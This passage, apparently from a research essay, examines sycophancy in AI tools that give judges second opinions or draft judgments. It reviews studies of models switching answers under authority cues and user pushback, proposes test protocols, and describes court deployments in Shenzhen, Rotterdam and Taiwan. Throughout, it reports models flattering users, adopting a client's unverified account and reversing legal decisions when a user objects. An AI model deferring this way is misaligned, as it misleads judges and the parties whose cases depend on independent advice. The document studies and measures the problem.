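| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Some open models showed a much larger difference. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7% of economics questions when its earlier answers agreed and on 77% when they varied. Guo and colleagues call switching when the earlier answers agree (zero entropy) "pure sycophancy" and attribute the additional switching when they vary to uncertainty. The label is doubtful, because the message used to get these figures only invited the model to consider another option and did not say that the user believed it. A model might switch because it took the invitation as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

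To test authority, they compared that neutral message with one that said "I believe the correct answer is" followed by the new option, and another that said an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had suggested it. They describe this as varying the user's perceived expertise, though the last version again attributes the view to third parties. On economics questions, the more authoritative messages made Mistral and Qwen models switch more even when their earlier answers had been unanimous. With GPT-5.4, the messages didn't affect switching when earlier answers had been unanimous, but they changed how switching increased with uncertainty. If this holds for legal questions, naming a senior judge would make little difference on a point where GPT-5.4's answers were already consistent, and could make a larger one on a less certain point such as waiver.

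That is also where biased ratings have the greatest effect, according to Shapira and colleagues' formula. But a legal point can be uncertain either because the model doesn't know the relevant law or because the law leaves room for two answers. Guo and colleagues aimed to measure gaps in a model's knowledge, and on a question like Pellow's, repeated sampling could not distinguish such a gap from a real legal dispute.

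Some deference to expertise is reasonable. A physician is more likely than a first-year student to be right about a diagnosis, and experiments in which the expert is always wrong do not measure the benefit of listening to one. When Mammen and colleagues had the physician endorse the correct answer, the DeepSeek model that had lost 36 points under a wrong hint gained 38. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* similarly argues that deference to users is one case of a model revising its answer as new information arrives. Deference becomes a problem when the model gives an unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves, but a crude correction could make the model less responsive to real information.

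The argument is weaker when a judge asks for a second opinion. A physician's hint might reflect knowledge the model lacks, but Judge Brandt formed her provisional view from papers she has summarised for the tool. If the tool treats her view as further evidence, it counts the same papers twice. If she knows more than the papers show, perhaps from hearing the engineer give evidence, she can tell the tool what she knows instead of relying on her rank.

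### Several authorities and the position of the claim

Appeal courts and many arbitral tribunals decide in panels, so the tool may receive several people's views. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) compared how often models followed one expert with how often they followed two who agreed. The experts were invented professors and prizewinners, each with a one-sentence biography, who endorsed wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Five models of about 8 billion parameters followed a single expert 62.3% of the time on average and a pair 79.2% of the time.

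The raw averages don't isolate the effect of a second expert, because the two-expert prompts always put the question first and the experts' claims last, while only some single-expert prompts did. Among prompts with that layout, average agreement was 64% with one expert and 80% with two. Agreement rose in all five models, by 5 to 25 points. The wording still differed slightly, since the two-expert prompt described the second expert as renowned and said that this expert "also agrees".

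Moving a single expert's claim to the end of the prompt, without changing the prompt's content, also raised agreement by 2.6 to 9.9 points, depending on the model. The paper's main text places the claim's earlier position before the question, while its appendix places it after the question but before the expert's biography. Ben Natan and Tsur saw a similar order effect in their bets.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the model's answer. In four of the five models, the claim itself accounted for a larger share of the expert's influence when the model deferred than when it didn't, and they conclude that models respond more to the claim than to the credentials. That fits the view that the presence of an opinion matters most. It doesn't settle the dispute over rank, because the prompts attributed the claim only to experts with impressive credentials.

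Suppose three judges hear an appeal in Pellow's case, and two have circulated notes in favour of waiver. The third has doubts and asks the tool for its view, with the notes in the file. If legal questions behave like these exam questions, the notes would push the tool's answer towards the majority's view. The third judge, who most needs an independent view, would be less likely to get one, and might drop her doubts because the tool also seemed to disagree with her. The experiment included no expert who disagreed, so it does not show whether a dissenting note from her would offset the other two.

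It can be sensible to give two concurring judges more weight than one. If each has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no point and they reached their views separately, the chance that they are right when they agree is:

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

If the second judge simply adopted the first one's view, the chance remains 0.70. Two short notes may not show whether the second judge reached the view independently, and a tool that assumes so will give the majority's view too much weight.

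Panels also tend to write as "we", and this was the most influential wording that Seo and colleagues tried. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, average accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. The wording had a strong effect even on questions that the models found easy. The researchers acknowledge that "we" included the model, so the prompt may have read as a request to repeat the group's opinion. A panel that writes "we are minded to allow the appeal" and asks what *you* think would be sending a different message, because its "we" leaves out the model.

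### Judges and legal questions

The most direct evidence about legal rank comes from Mammen and colleagues, who included law exam questions among their tests of 11 models and attributed wrong answers to speakers of different ranks. Gemma 3 12B scored 46% without a hint. Its accuracy fell to 31% when the wrong answer was attributed to an undergraduate law student, 21% for a third-year law student, 25% for a law clerk and 6% for a senior legal counsel. Senior counsel lowered accuracy by far the most, but the clerk lowered it less than the third-year student, so the effect did not strictly follow professional rank.

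Some results in the same study suggest its method is unreliable for certain models. The researchers recorded whichever answer letter a model rated most probable, without letting it write anything first. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 18 points higher on medical questions from one exam set when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer than with no hint. The model may have ruled out the student's choice, or the forced one-letter format may have made its no-hint score artificially low.

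*Who Endorsed It?* names "senior judge" in its ethics statement as a persona that could manipulate a model, but it does not include a judge among the ranks it tests. Legal studies of sycophancy have used other situations. In *DLawBench* (2026), the user is a client, and models acting as lawyers adopted the client's account or invented support for it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) put misleading legal authority in the prompt and found that larger models were no better at resisting it.

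None of these experiments presents the user as the judge who will decide the case. Seo and colleagues came closest to imitating a judge's power over the tool by adding the line "I will be evaluating your response" to some requests. Compared with a line expressing trust in AI expertise, it changed accuracy by no more than two points. They think authority had little effect partly because each of their questions had a single verifiable answer, so their result is only weak reassurance that a model won't defer on a contested point like waiver.

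The experiments on rank also differ from court work in that most required a multiple-choice letter and the rest a short answer. Most of the models were small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters in the studies by Joswin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues. The commercial models were GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and developers have since released newer ones.

A direct test would give a model Pellow's file in four versions. The user would be either a law student or the judge hearing the claim, and would either state a lean towards Pellow or state none. If A is the share of answers that favour Pellow, then:

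authority effect = [A(judge, lean) − A(judge, no lean)] − [A(student, lean) − A(student, no lean)]

The versions without a lean are necessary because the word "judge" might change the answer by itself, for instance by making the model more cautious. Suppose the judge's lean raised A from 55% to 80% and the student's raised it from 50% to 70%. The tool would have moved 25 points for the judge and 20 for the student, an authority effect of 5 points. In this example, most of the shift would have occurred whoever was asking, so hiding the judge's title would help much less than hiding her lean. A fifth and sixth version, in which a clerk either reports the judge's view or mentions her without giving her view, would show whether the tool defers more to a judge whose view is reported than to one who types it herself.

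## Testing deference on legal questions, and what agreement is worth

A tool could ignore Judge Brandt's rank and still follow her lean. Even if it ignored both, it could still give her a poor second opinion. A proper test therefore makes two separate changes to Pellow's file. The tool's answer should stay the same when the judge's lean is changed, but should change when a material fact is changed.

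### Two changes to the same file

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, gave these two requirements formal definitions. Write π(· | P, C, Q) for the answers, with their probabilities, that a model gives to question Q when its prompt contains evidence C and the user applies pressure P. The symbol ∅ means no pressure, and C′ is other evidence that supports the opposite answer. The definitions are:

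pressure independence: π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q)

evidence responsiveness: π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q)

Pressure includes claims of authority, emotional investment and repeated objections, but not facts or reasons. In Pellow's case, Q is whether the supplier waived the notice clause, C is the file as it stands, and C′ is the same file without the engineer's visit. The pressure is Judge Brandt's remark that she is inclined to find waiver.

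The researchers tested each question with both sets of evidence and three levels of pressure, and the user always asserted the opinion that C supported. When the model had C′ instead, it had to resist the user to follow the evidence, and the researchers consider this the most revealing condition. For the court's tool, this would be a file with no engineer's visit and a judge who still favours waiver. The method compares each answer with the one the model gives without pressure, so it needs no answer key and can work on a contested legal point.

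Suppose a tester runs each of six versions of Pellow's file through the tool many times and records the share of answers in Pellow's favor. The figures are invented.

| Lean stated in the request | File with the engineer's visit | File without the visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% |
| Towards Pellow | 80% | 55% |
| Towards the supplier | 30% | 5% |

Suppose a tool repeats the judge's lean at rate s and otherwise answers as it would if no lean were stated, favouring Pellow in a share p of those answers. It then favours Pellow s + (1 − s)p of the time when the judge leans towards him, and (1 − s)p of the time when she leans towards the supplier. The difference is s, which is 0.5 for both files in the table (80 − 30 and 55 − 5 are both 50 points). Averaging this difference over many cases gives the tool's lean-following rate, but the tester should also look at individual cases, because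 a tool that followed the lean in some and opposed it in others could average zero.

The table also shows that following the lean makes the answer less responsive to evidence. Removing the visit moves the answer by 50 points when the request states no lean, but only 25 when it states a lean in either direction.

Real models can still have one of the two properties without the other. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the outcomes recorded on past cases separately from the facts, and models that did not respond to the outcomes still responded to the facts.

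The formal definition of evidence responsiveness requires only that the answers differ, so a tool that found waiver *less* often when the engineer visited would satisfy it. A tester should write down beforehand which way each change of fact should move the answer, and include a change that should not affect it, such as a different make of refrigeration unit.

A tool could also pass the pressure test by always replying that the point is finely balanced. When Mohsin and colleagues trained models on their definitions, early runs drifted into short, hedging replies. Their scoring rule penalises non-committal language. Before that training, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored zero for hedging and agreement on factual questions but had the highest score of seven models on questions of opinion. A tool's good behaviour on questions with right answers may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles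 a point like waiver.

The tester should state leans in both directions, because a model may follow one more readily than the other. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI models that grade other AI systems' work. On four of five datasets, a hint that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a matching hint that it had succeeded. Hints that asserted a fault had far more effect than hints that asked the model to check for one. If legal tools behave similarly, a test that used only leans towards claimants could miss a tool's deference to judges who wanted to dismiss the claim.

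### A protocol for legal tools

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes a similar test for legal tools. Its example comes from a lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT. A woman who had settled her disability claim asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he refused because she had signed a release. She gave ChatGPT his reply and asked if he was gaslighting her, and its answer was yes.

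In the proposed test, the tester gives a system the same letter and the same neutral instruction twice, once with a hint that the user hopes the letter is wrong and once without. The tester compares the conclusion, the confidence, the authorities each answer cites, the treatment of unfavourable law and the recommended action. The tester then changes a fact that ought to matter, for example that the woman signed the release. Refusing to engage counts as an answer, and disagreeing by default is as much a defect as agreeing by default. The article presents no results from the test.

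A lean can distort a memo without changing its conclusion, so it is important to compare more than the conclusions. Judge Brandt's tool might call waiver "arguable" in both versions but omit the strictest ruling on notice clauses when given her view. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) presents a way to measure such omissions. A model extracts the facts and steps of reasoning from a ruling, labels each one favourable or unfavourable to a particular side, and checks whether a summary includes it. The score is the share of favourable points in the summary minus the share of unfavourable ones.

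Suppose a neutral request produced a memo with 80% of the points for Pellow and 80% of those against him, for a score of zero. If stating the lean changed those shares to 85% and 55%, the score would be 30 points, even if both memos reached the same conclusion.

Stanford's protocol also calls for repeated trials and whole conversations, because a system may pass a single-question test but drift toward the user's view later. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), which covered general topics, found that agreement with the user's stance rose from 22% to 71% during one kind of conversation and from 41% to 78% during another.

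### What the judge learns when the tool agrees

The lean-following rate determines how much the tool's agreement is worth. Suppose Judge Brandt's leans are right in 80 of 100 cases, and the tool would be right in 85 if it answered without knowing them. Suppose also that each case has two possible outcomes and that the judge's errors are independent of the tool's. A case like Pellow's needs a stand-in for the right answer, such as the result a full appeal court would reach.

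Let h be the probability that her lean is right and a the probability that the tool's own answer is right. If her lean is right, the tool agrees with probability s + (1 − s)a. If her lean is wrong, the tool agrees with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − a), because it either follows her or independently makes the same mistake. Once the tool has agreed, the probability that her lean is right is:

h[s + (1 − s)a] ÷ {h[s + (1 − s)a] + (1 − h)[s + (1 − s)(1 − a)]}

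With s = 0, the tool agrees with 68 of her 80 correct leans and 3 of her 20 wrong ones. Her lean is therefore correct in 68 of the 71 cases where they agree, or 95.8%. The table gives the results for other tools.

| Tool | Cases in which it agrees | Lean right when it agrees | Wrong leans it challenges | Right leans it challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 71 | 95.8% | 17 of 20 | 12 of 80 |
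| s = 0.5 | 85.5 | 86.5% | 8.5 of 20 | 6 of 80 |
| s = 1 | 100 | 80% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Always disagrees | 0 | It never agrees | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |

When an independent tool agrees with the decision-maker, the chance that she is right rises by almost 16 percentage points. The gain falls to 6.5 points if the tool follows her half the time, and to zero if it always follows her.

A judge can't work out s from how often the tool agrees with her. A tool with s = 0.5 would agree in 85.5% of her cases, but so would an independent tool that was 85.5% accurate if she were always right. If she thinks highly of her own judgment, she could easily take frequent agreement as confirmation of it.

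A challenge, however, is equally informative at any value of s below 1. With s = 0, the tool challenges Judge Brandt 29 times, and her lean is wrong in 17 of those cases. With s = 0.5, it challenges her 14.5 times, and her lean is wrong in 8.5. Her lean is wrong in 59% of challenges either way, because the tool disagrees with her only when it gives its own answer. She should therefore take a challenge seriously even if she knows that the tool often follows her lean.

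A tool that always disagreed would challenge every wrong lean, but its objections would carry no information. Her lean would be wrong in 20% of the cases it challenged, the same as her overall error rate. Like a tool that always agrees, it would base its answer entirely on her lean.

A tool that is only partly contrarian is harder to spot. Suppose a tool automatically opposes her in half of cases and gives its own answer in the rest. It would challenge 18.5 of her wrong leans, slightly more than the independent tool, but also 46 of her right ones. Only 29% of its challenges would be correct. A vendor that reported only how many judicial errors the tool caught could present it as an improvement.

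### When the judge and the tool make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption that matters most. In the example, the tool makes 15 errors in 100 cases, and if these are independent of the judge's errors, only three fall among her 20 wrong leans. If nine did, the tool would still be 85% accurate and s would still be zero. But her lean would be right in only 89.2% of the cases where they agreed, and the tool would challenge 11 wrong leans instead of 17.

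Judges and tools can easily make the same mistakes. They may both misread an ambiguous clause or miss the same ruling, and the tool can't account for a fact that the judge left out of her summary. As in Schlegel's moot case, a paired test would not reveal the omission.

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly a model's errors can cluster. They asked nine open models the same questions in many wordings, some of which named a wrong answer. Of their 756 cases, 294 came from law. In 51.5% of cases, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly under every multiple-choice wording that named a wrong option. If its errors had been independent across wordings, it would have done so in about 1.5%. This suggests that asking the tool again in different words provides much less confirmation than consulting an independent source. The result does not measure errors that a model shares with a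 judge.

The formula also assumes that the tool follows right and wrong leans equally often. Guo and colleagues found that models switched more often when their earlier answers had varied, so a tool may defer most on difficult points, where the judge is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose it followed 45% of her right leans and 70% of her wrong ones. The average would still be 50%, but she would be right only 83.1% of the time when the tool agreed with her, and it would challenge only about five wrong leans.

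The two accuracy rates should describe the cases on which she seeks a second opinion. On close points, her leans might be right 60% of the time and the tool 70%. If the tool reached its answers independently, she would be right in 77.8% of the cases where they agreed. That would fall to 66.2% if the tool simply adopted her lean half the time (s = 0.5). Assuming only two possible outcomes is less of a problem for a question like waiver, but it doesn't fit damages, where a judge and a tool can choose from a wide range of figures.

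### Trust in documents

Several legal studies measure something that looks like deference to a judge but has a different cause. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* tests whether models trust misleading legal texts. Its benchmark contains 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one repeals another or extends its validity. The models answered without documents, with the genuine documents, and with altered versions with changed details such as dates or jurisdiction. The instructions allowed them to disregard material that seemed misleading.

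| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the altered texts led the two stronger models towards wrong answers. GPT-OSS 20B's score fell from 53.9% without documents to 35.7% when the researchers altered only a fifth of the text.

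It is debatable whether this is sycophancy. No user expressed a view in these tests, and a model has some reason to accept an apparently official document stating that a regulation expired in 2019. Relying on the documents also helped the model when they were genuine. The tests are relevant to a judge whose tool retrieves an outdated ruling or relies on a false citation in a party's brief, but they do not provide an estimate of s.

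The researchers argue that models are especially vulnerable in law because legal answers depend heavily on which authorities are valid. Their results only partly support this. When given altered documents, GPT-OSS 120B scored 54.8% on medical questions, far above its legal score. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 18.8% in medicine, and all four of the smallest models did worse in medicine than in law.

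### Trust in a client's story

*DLawBench* tests how models handle something closer to a user's opinion, a client's beliefs about the facts of a case. It uses 461 Chinese and US court cases, and legal experts wrote two versions of each important fact, one as the client believed it and one as the court recorded it. A model acting as a lawyer interviews a simulated client who knows only the client's version, for up to ten turns, and then writes a legal memo. Other models score how many of the facts the memo covers and how many it handles correctly given the court record.

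When a model's memo covers the facts but handles them badly, the model may have adopted the client's account. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, scored 0.837 out of 1 for coverage and 0.583 for handling. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.950 for coverage and 0.100 for handling. It accepted the client's theory that his employer had underpaid his wages without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled him to the bonus.

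The gap could also reflect poor legal analysis. The benchmark can't separate this from deference to the client because it has no client who describes the same facts without favouring a theory. It does vary the client's manner, and models did worse with clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk than with those who challenged them. If models simply gave in to forceful users, they should have done worse with the clients who challenged them.

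A lawyer also has a duty to advance the client's interests, though not to believe everything the client says. A judge has no side to advance and normally has both parties' papers. A tool that accepted a client's story without question might do better with the supplier's statement in the same file.

Cho and colleagues tested roles of this kind directly by having two models summarise 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions from the perspective of a judge, a prosecutor or a party's lawyer. Summaries for the parties' lawyers generally included fewer of the facts than those for judges. However, the lawyers' prompts included instructions to set out arguments that supported the client, so the user had partly asked for a one-sided summary. The judge's prompt stressed impartiality and included no preferred outcome.

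The slant in the selection of facts was also small. In criminal cases, summaries written for no particular role favoured the defendant slightly more than those written for defence lawyers. Cho and colleagues are more concerned about tools that infer a user's role from past conversations and tailor a summary without being asked, which their experiment did not test.

### The stronger advocate

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, used questions much closer to Pellow's. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side from different advocates.

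Chance decided which advocate argued for which party, so an advocate should have won about half its contests if the quality of argument made no difference. For any pair of advocates, the researchers defined persuadability as:

|m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n contests. The result runs from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Averaged over all pairs, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won roughly 58–70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of their contests, depending on which model judged.

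Some of this influence is desirable, because a better argument should be able to win. When the same advocate argued against itself, the version that had the real arguments from the appeal won more often in all eight match-ups, although the effect was small. The models were therefore responding at least partly to legal content.

A low persuadability score can also be misleading. GPT-5-nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, was the least persuadable model in the study, but reversing the order of the parties changed its decision in 58% of trials, against 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It seems to have been poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones. A paired test that checked only whether a tool's answer stayed the same when the decision-maker stated a lean could likewise make an incompetent tool look sound.

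The two advocates were third parties, and nobody told the model which result the user preferred. A smaller trial in the same study came closer to testing deference to a user's lean. The models first decided each case without arguments. They then received an argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as the user's reply to their original decision. The table shows how often they changed their decisions.

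| Model | Argument in a fresh prompt | Argument as a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 74% | 46% |

The arguments were of the same quality in both columns, so their legal content can't explain why the Claude models changed sides much more often in a conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 and the DeepSeek model changed sides less often in a conversation, apparently because seeing their original decision anchored them to it.

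If Judge Brandt asked for a view, disliked it and replied with the case for waiver, the exchange would match the right-hand column. But the trial doesn't isolate the effect of a judge's lean, because the user supplied a full argument along with the objection. A cleaner test would compare that reply with one that said only "I'm minded to go the other way."

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models played jurors, and adding a statement from the defendant left about 70–80% of their decisions unchanged. Some statements did not help the defendant at all. A model that is rarely swayed by a defendant might still defer to the judge who is using it.

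### Models that apply the law more strictly than judges

There is also evidence that models resist improper influences on legal decisions better than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment on GPT-4o that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

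Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, much as with law students, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran also tried prompting GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, without success.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports another comparison that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

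The war crimes experiment resembles the test described above, because it changed one feature that should matter and one that arguably should not. GPT-4o responded to the first and not the second. This is a good reason not to assume that a model's tendency to please users must carry over into its legal reasoning. A tool that applies precedent this firmly might advise Judge Brandt that the clause bars Pellow's claim, whatever she hopes to find.

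But a sympathetic defendant is part of the case, and the experiment did not tell GPT-4o which result the user preferred, so it did not test deference to the user's lean. A version of the same model was flattering ChatGPT users in April 2025, so a model can follow precedent in one setting and still be sycophantic in another. Clear rules also leave a model less room to defer than it would have on a less clear-cut question, such as whether sending an engineer amounted to waiver.

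Posner does not think strictness is always a strength. Judges may depart from a rule because they have discretion or because applying it would be unfair. He asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. A tool that applied every notice clause literally would have a low lean-following rate, but it could give Judge Brandt poor advice if the law required her to weigh the supplier's conduct.

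### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared the second opinions a model gives on a legal dispute when a judge has told it their tentative view and when the judge hasn't. Nobody therefore has a reliable value of s for a court's tool, and the 0.5 in the worked example is only an illustration.

Suttle and Lillis's split appeals already provide much of the material for such an experiment. Competent judges disagreed on these appeals, so a lean in either direction would be credible. Lawyers could alter one decisive fact in each case and record how the change should affect the answer. The researchers would also need recent or invented disputes, since a model's training data may include the outcomes of published appeals. They would need to test the complete tool, including its system prompt and retrieval, because results for the underlying model alone might not apply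 to the tool.

They would also need more than 15 cases. If reversing the lean never changed the tool's answer in 15 unrelated cases, the true lean-following rate could still be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 cases, that upper limit would fall to about 3%. A rate of 18% would matter to a court choosing a tool, because at s = 0.18 the tool in the worked example would challenge about 14 of the judge's 20 wrong leans instead of 17.

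## Writing the reasons after the result has been chosen

Suppose Judge Brandt has decided that the supplier waived the notice clause. She no longer wants a second opinion and tells the tool to write the reasons. The tool should follow her decision this time. But writing the reasons herself might have shown her that the result was wrong, and she is less likely to find that out from a finished draft.

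### Three steps in Shenzhen

Judges in Shenzhen already use a language model on a large scale to draft reasons for results they have chosen. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) report that the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. They draw on behavioural research to predict that this may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed.

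They also ran an experiment with real judges, but the evidence was mixed, so the prediction remains a plausible hypothesis. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025), Liu warned that a judge with a convenient tool may write and think less thoroughly. "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want", he said. The magazine reports that this line of research "has found" that AI may reinforce judicial bias, which sounds more certain than the mixed evidence supports.

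*深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet from Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat, describes the software in similar terms. The Shenzhen court completed it in June 2024, and it covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases. The software compares material to find doubtful points, prompts the judge to rule on them, and then helps draft a judgment based on the result the judge has decided.

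Liu and Li expect the three steps to last however much the technology improves, because judges, not machines, are responsible for the decision. That is a good argument for letting the judge make the final decision, but it doesn't show that she must form a view before consulting the tool. She could first read a neutral memo, like the one Schlegel asked his research tool for, and still be fully responsible for the ruling.

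Shenzhen's software is also used before the judge decides, when it helps her read the file and prepares an outline for the hearing. In Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, senior judge Fu Luqi recalls a case in which the software found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which prompted further questions at trial. So the judge's "initial" decision may already reflect the tool's analysis of the case. This could help, since the tool can raise a doubt while she is still undecided.

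Official rules may preserve the pattern as much as accountability does. In *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, 孟 and 刘 (2026) drafted guidelines for the Shenzhen court and its research partners on AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks in several steps. (刘 is the Liu who studied the Shenzhen judges.) Their basic rule is that the judge decides and the agent executes. Developers must stop agents from offering suggested rulings or one-click conclusions, and the software should intercept requests for them. They also warn judges against just typing "generate the judgment", which skips the fact-finding and legal reasoning.

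These rules protect the judge's authority from the tool, but they also bar the tool from independently reaching a result that could contradict hers. They still require a person to confirm every key step, including the evidence, the facts and the law, and that could be a real check. If the tool made Judge Brandt confirm separately that the supplier knew it was giving up the clause, she could not skip over the point in a paragraph about the engineer's visit.

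### Faster judgments

The system has made drafting faster. Newsgd reports that preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes. According to the Hong Kong fact sheet, the system had helped draft 160,000 judgments by March 2025, and it cut the average time to close a case by 38 days and the appeal rate by 24%. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Courts in dozens more Chinese cities will introduce the system.

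The software may not account for all of that increase, because cases per judge also depend on how many people sue and how many judges a court employs. The starting point is also uncertain. Zheng's figures work out to 495 cases per judge in 2024, while Newsgd, writing that year, put the annual load at nearly 600. Shenzhen's judges each handled 261 more cases than the Guangdong provincial average in 2025, but judging the software's effect would require knowing the size of that gap before the software arrived.

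Only the appeal rate comes close to measuring quality, and it is ambiguous. Parties may appeal less often because the rulings are better, or because a fluent judgment makes a doubtful result look impossible to challenge. The share of appeals that succeed would help distinguish these explanations.

### Rotterdam and Taiwan

In a narrower test in March 2025, judges at the Rotterdam District Court used AI to structure and word the part of a criminal judgment that explains the sentence, the Dutch legal news site Advocatie reported. Criminal judges and a court lawyer reviewed the suggestions and changed them where necessary. The judges liked the efficiency and the clear structure, and stressed that AI had neither made nor prepared any decision.

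To protect confidentiality, they entered no private information. This was sensible, but it presumably left out some of the personal circumstances that bear on a sentence. Without those details, a tool can't flag that the sentence fits them badly.

Marc de Werd, a criminal judge at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, was less impressed. In *Presentation for AlgoSoc International conference* (2025), he called the experiment a high-risk use of AI on which nobody had taken action. He sees AI as a valuable "sparring partner" that can present counterarguments and expose weak reasoning. The Rotterdam experiment instead used it to help express a conclusion the judges had reached.

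Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting* describes a planned system in which the judge would select "guilty" or "not guilty" from a list, say whether the defendant had confessed, and choose the relevant articles of law. The software would then produce a complete draft with the facts, reasoning and sentence. Chunghwa Telecom developed the system for the Judicial Yuan, Taiwan's judicial authority, and trained it on judgments from 1996 to 2021.

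The Judicial Yuan intended to begin in September 2023 with cases of drink-driving and assisting fraud, because these usually involve simple facts and a single charge. Some legislators feared a "guilty judgement generator". The Judicial Yuan replied that judges would still determine the facts and make the final decision.

That reply addresses the fear that software would choose the verdict, but not the loss of a check on the judge, who could click "guilty" and receive an argument for guilt without having to construct one. One verdict might also be easier to write up than the other. If most of the old drink-driving judgments were convictions, the software would probably draft a conviction more fluently than an acquittal, and a judge who wanted to acquit would have more rewriting to do.

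The Judicial Reform Foundation, a campaign group, held a press conference on the plan's risks on September 26, 2023. On October 6 the Judicial Yuan announced that it was preparing guidelines and reviewing the launch date. It postponed the trial run to November and narrowed it to drink-driving cases in two district courts. Liu Ying-Ting (2026), in *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents*, records that the Judicial Yuan suspended the system. The order of events suggests that it did so in late 2023 because of the criticism, but neither the date nor the motive is certain. Liu would keep generative AI out of the core of a judgment and allow it mainly for routine enforcement documents.

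### When a judgment won't write

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write". The result seemed right after the hearing, but when the judge writes out the reasons, one step doesn't follow from the last, and she has to find a better reason or change the result. This can happen because she has to work out every step of the argument herself. A language model will supply those steps for her, and it can do so for either side, as the AI advocates did in Suttle and Lillis's split appeals.

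If Judge Brandt asked for reasons in Pellow's favour, she might receive this:

> The notice clause exists so that the supplier learns of a fault in time to inspect it. The supplier knew of this fault on day two and inspected the room on day three. It sent its engineer without mentioning the clause, which led Mr Pellow to believe that he did not need to do anything more. The supplier cannot now rely on the absence of a letter, because it already had the information the letter would have contained.

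If she had decided to dismiss the claim, she might receive this instead:

> The parties agreed that notice must be in writing and must arrive within seven days. A party gives up the right to such notice only by clear words or conduct. Sending an engineer was as consistent with wanting to limit the damage as with abandoning the clause. Mr Pellow still had four days to write after the visit, and he did not.

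Neither draft contains an invented event, though the claim that Pellow was misled would need evidence. The draft for Pellow leaves out the four days he had left, and the draft for the supplier leaves out the purpose of the clause, which the inspection had arguably served. Both leave out who sent the engineer and whether that person had any authority to give up the company's rights. Judge Brandt might stop to check this if she were writing "By sending its engineer" by hand, but she is more likely to read past the same words in a polished draft.

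A convincing draft is weaker evidence that she is right if she would often get one for a wrong result too. In the earlier example, 80 of her 100 leans are right. Suppose that, writing by hand, she can produce convincing reasons for 90% of her right leans and 50% of her wrong ones. That makes 82 convincing drafts, 72 of them for the right result, so a convincing draft raises the chance that she is right from 80% to 88%. Suppose also that the tool can produce convincing reasons for 98% of her right leans and 95% of her wrong ones. A convincing draft then raises the chance to only 80.5%, although it may well leave her feeling just as sure.

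The tool's reasons may also be wrong, as when Qwen reinterpreted a symptom to fit a physician's answer. The problem with the drafts for Pellow's case is harder to detect, because someone who checked each fact and authority might find no errors.

### Explanations that follow a label

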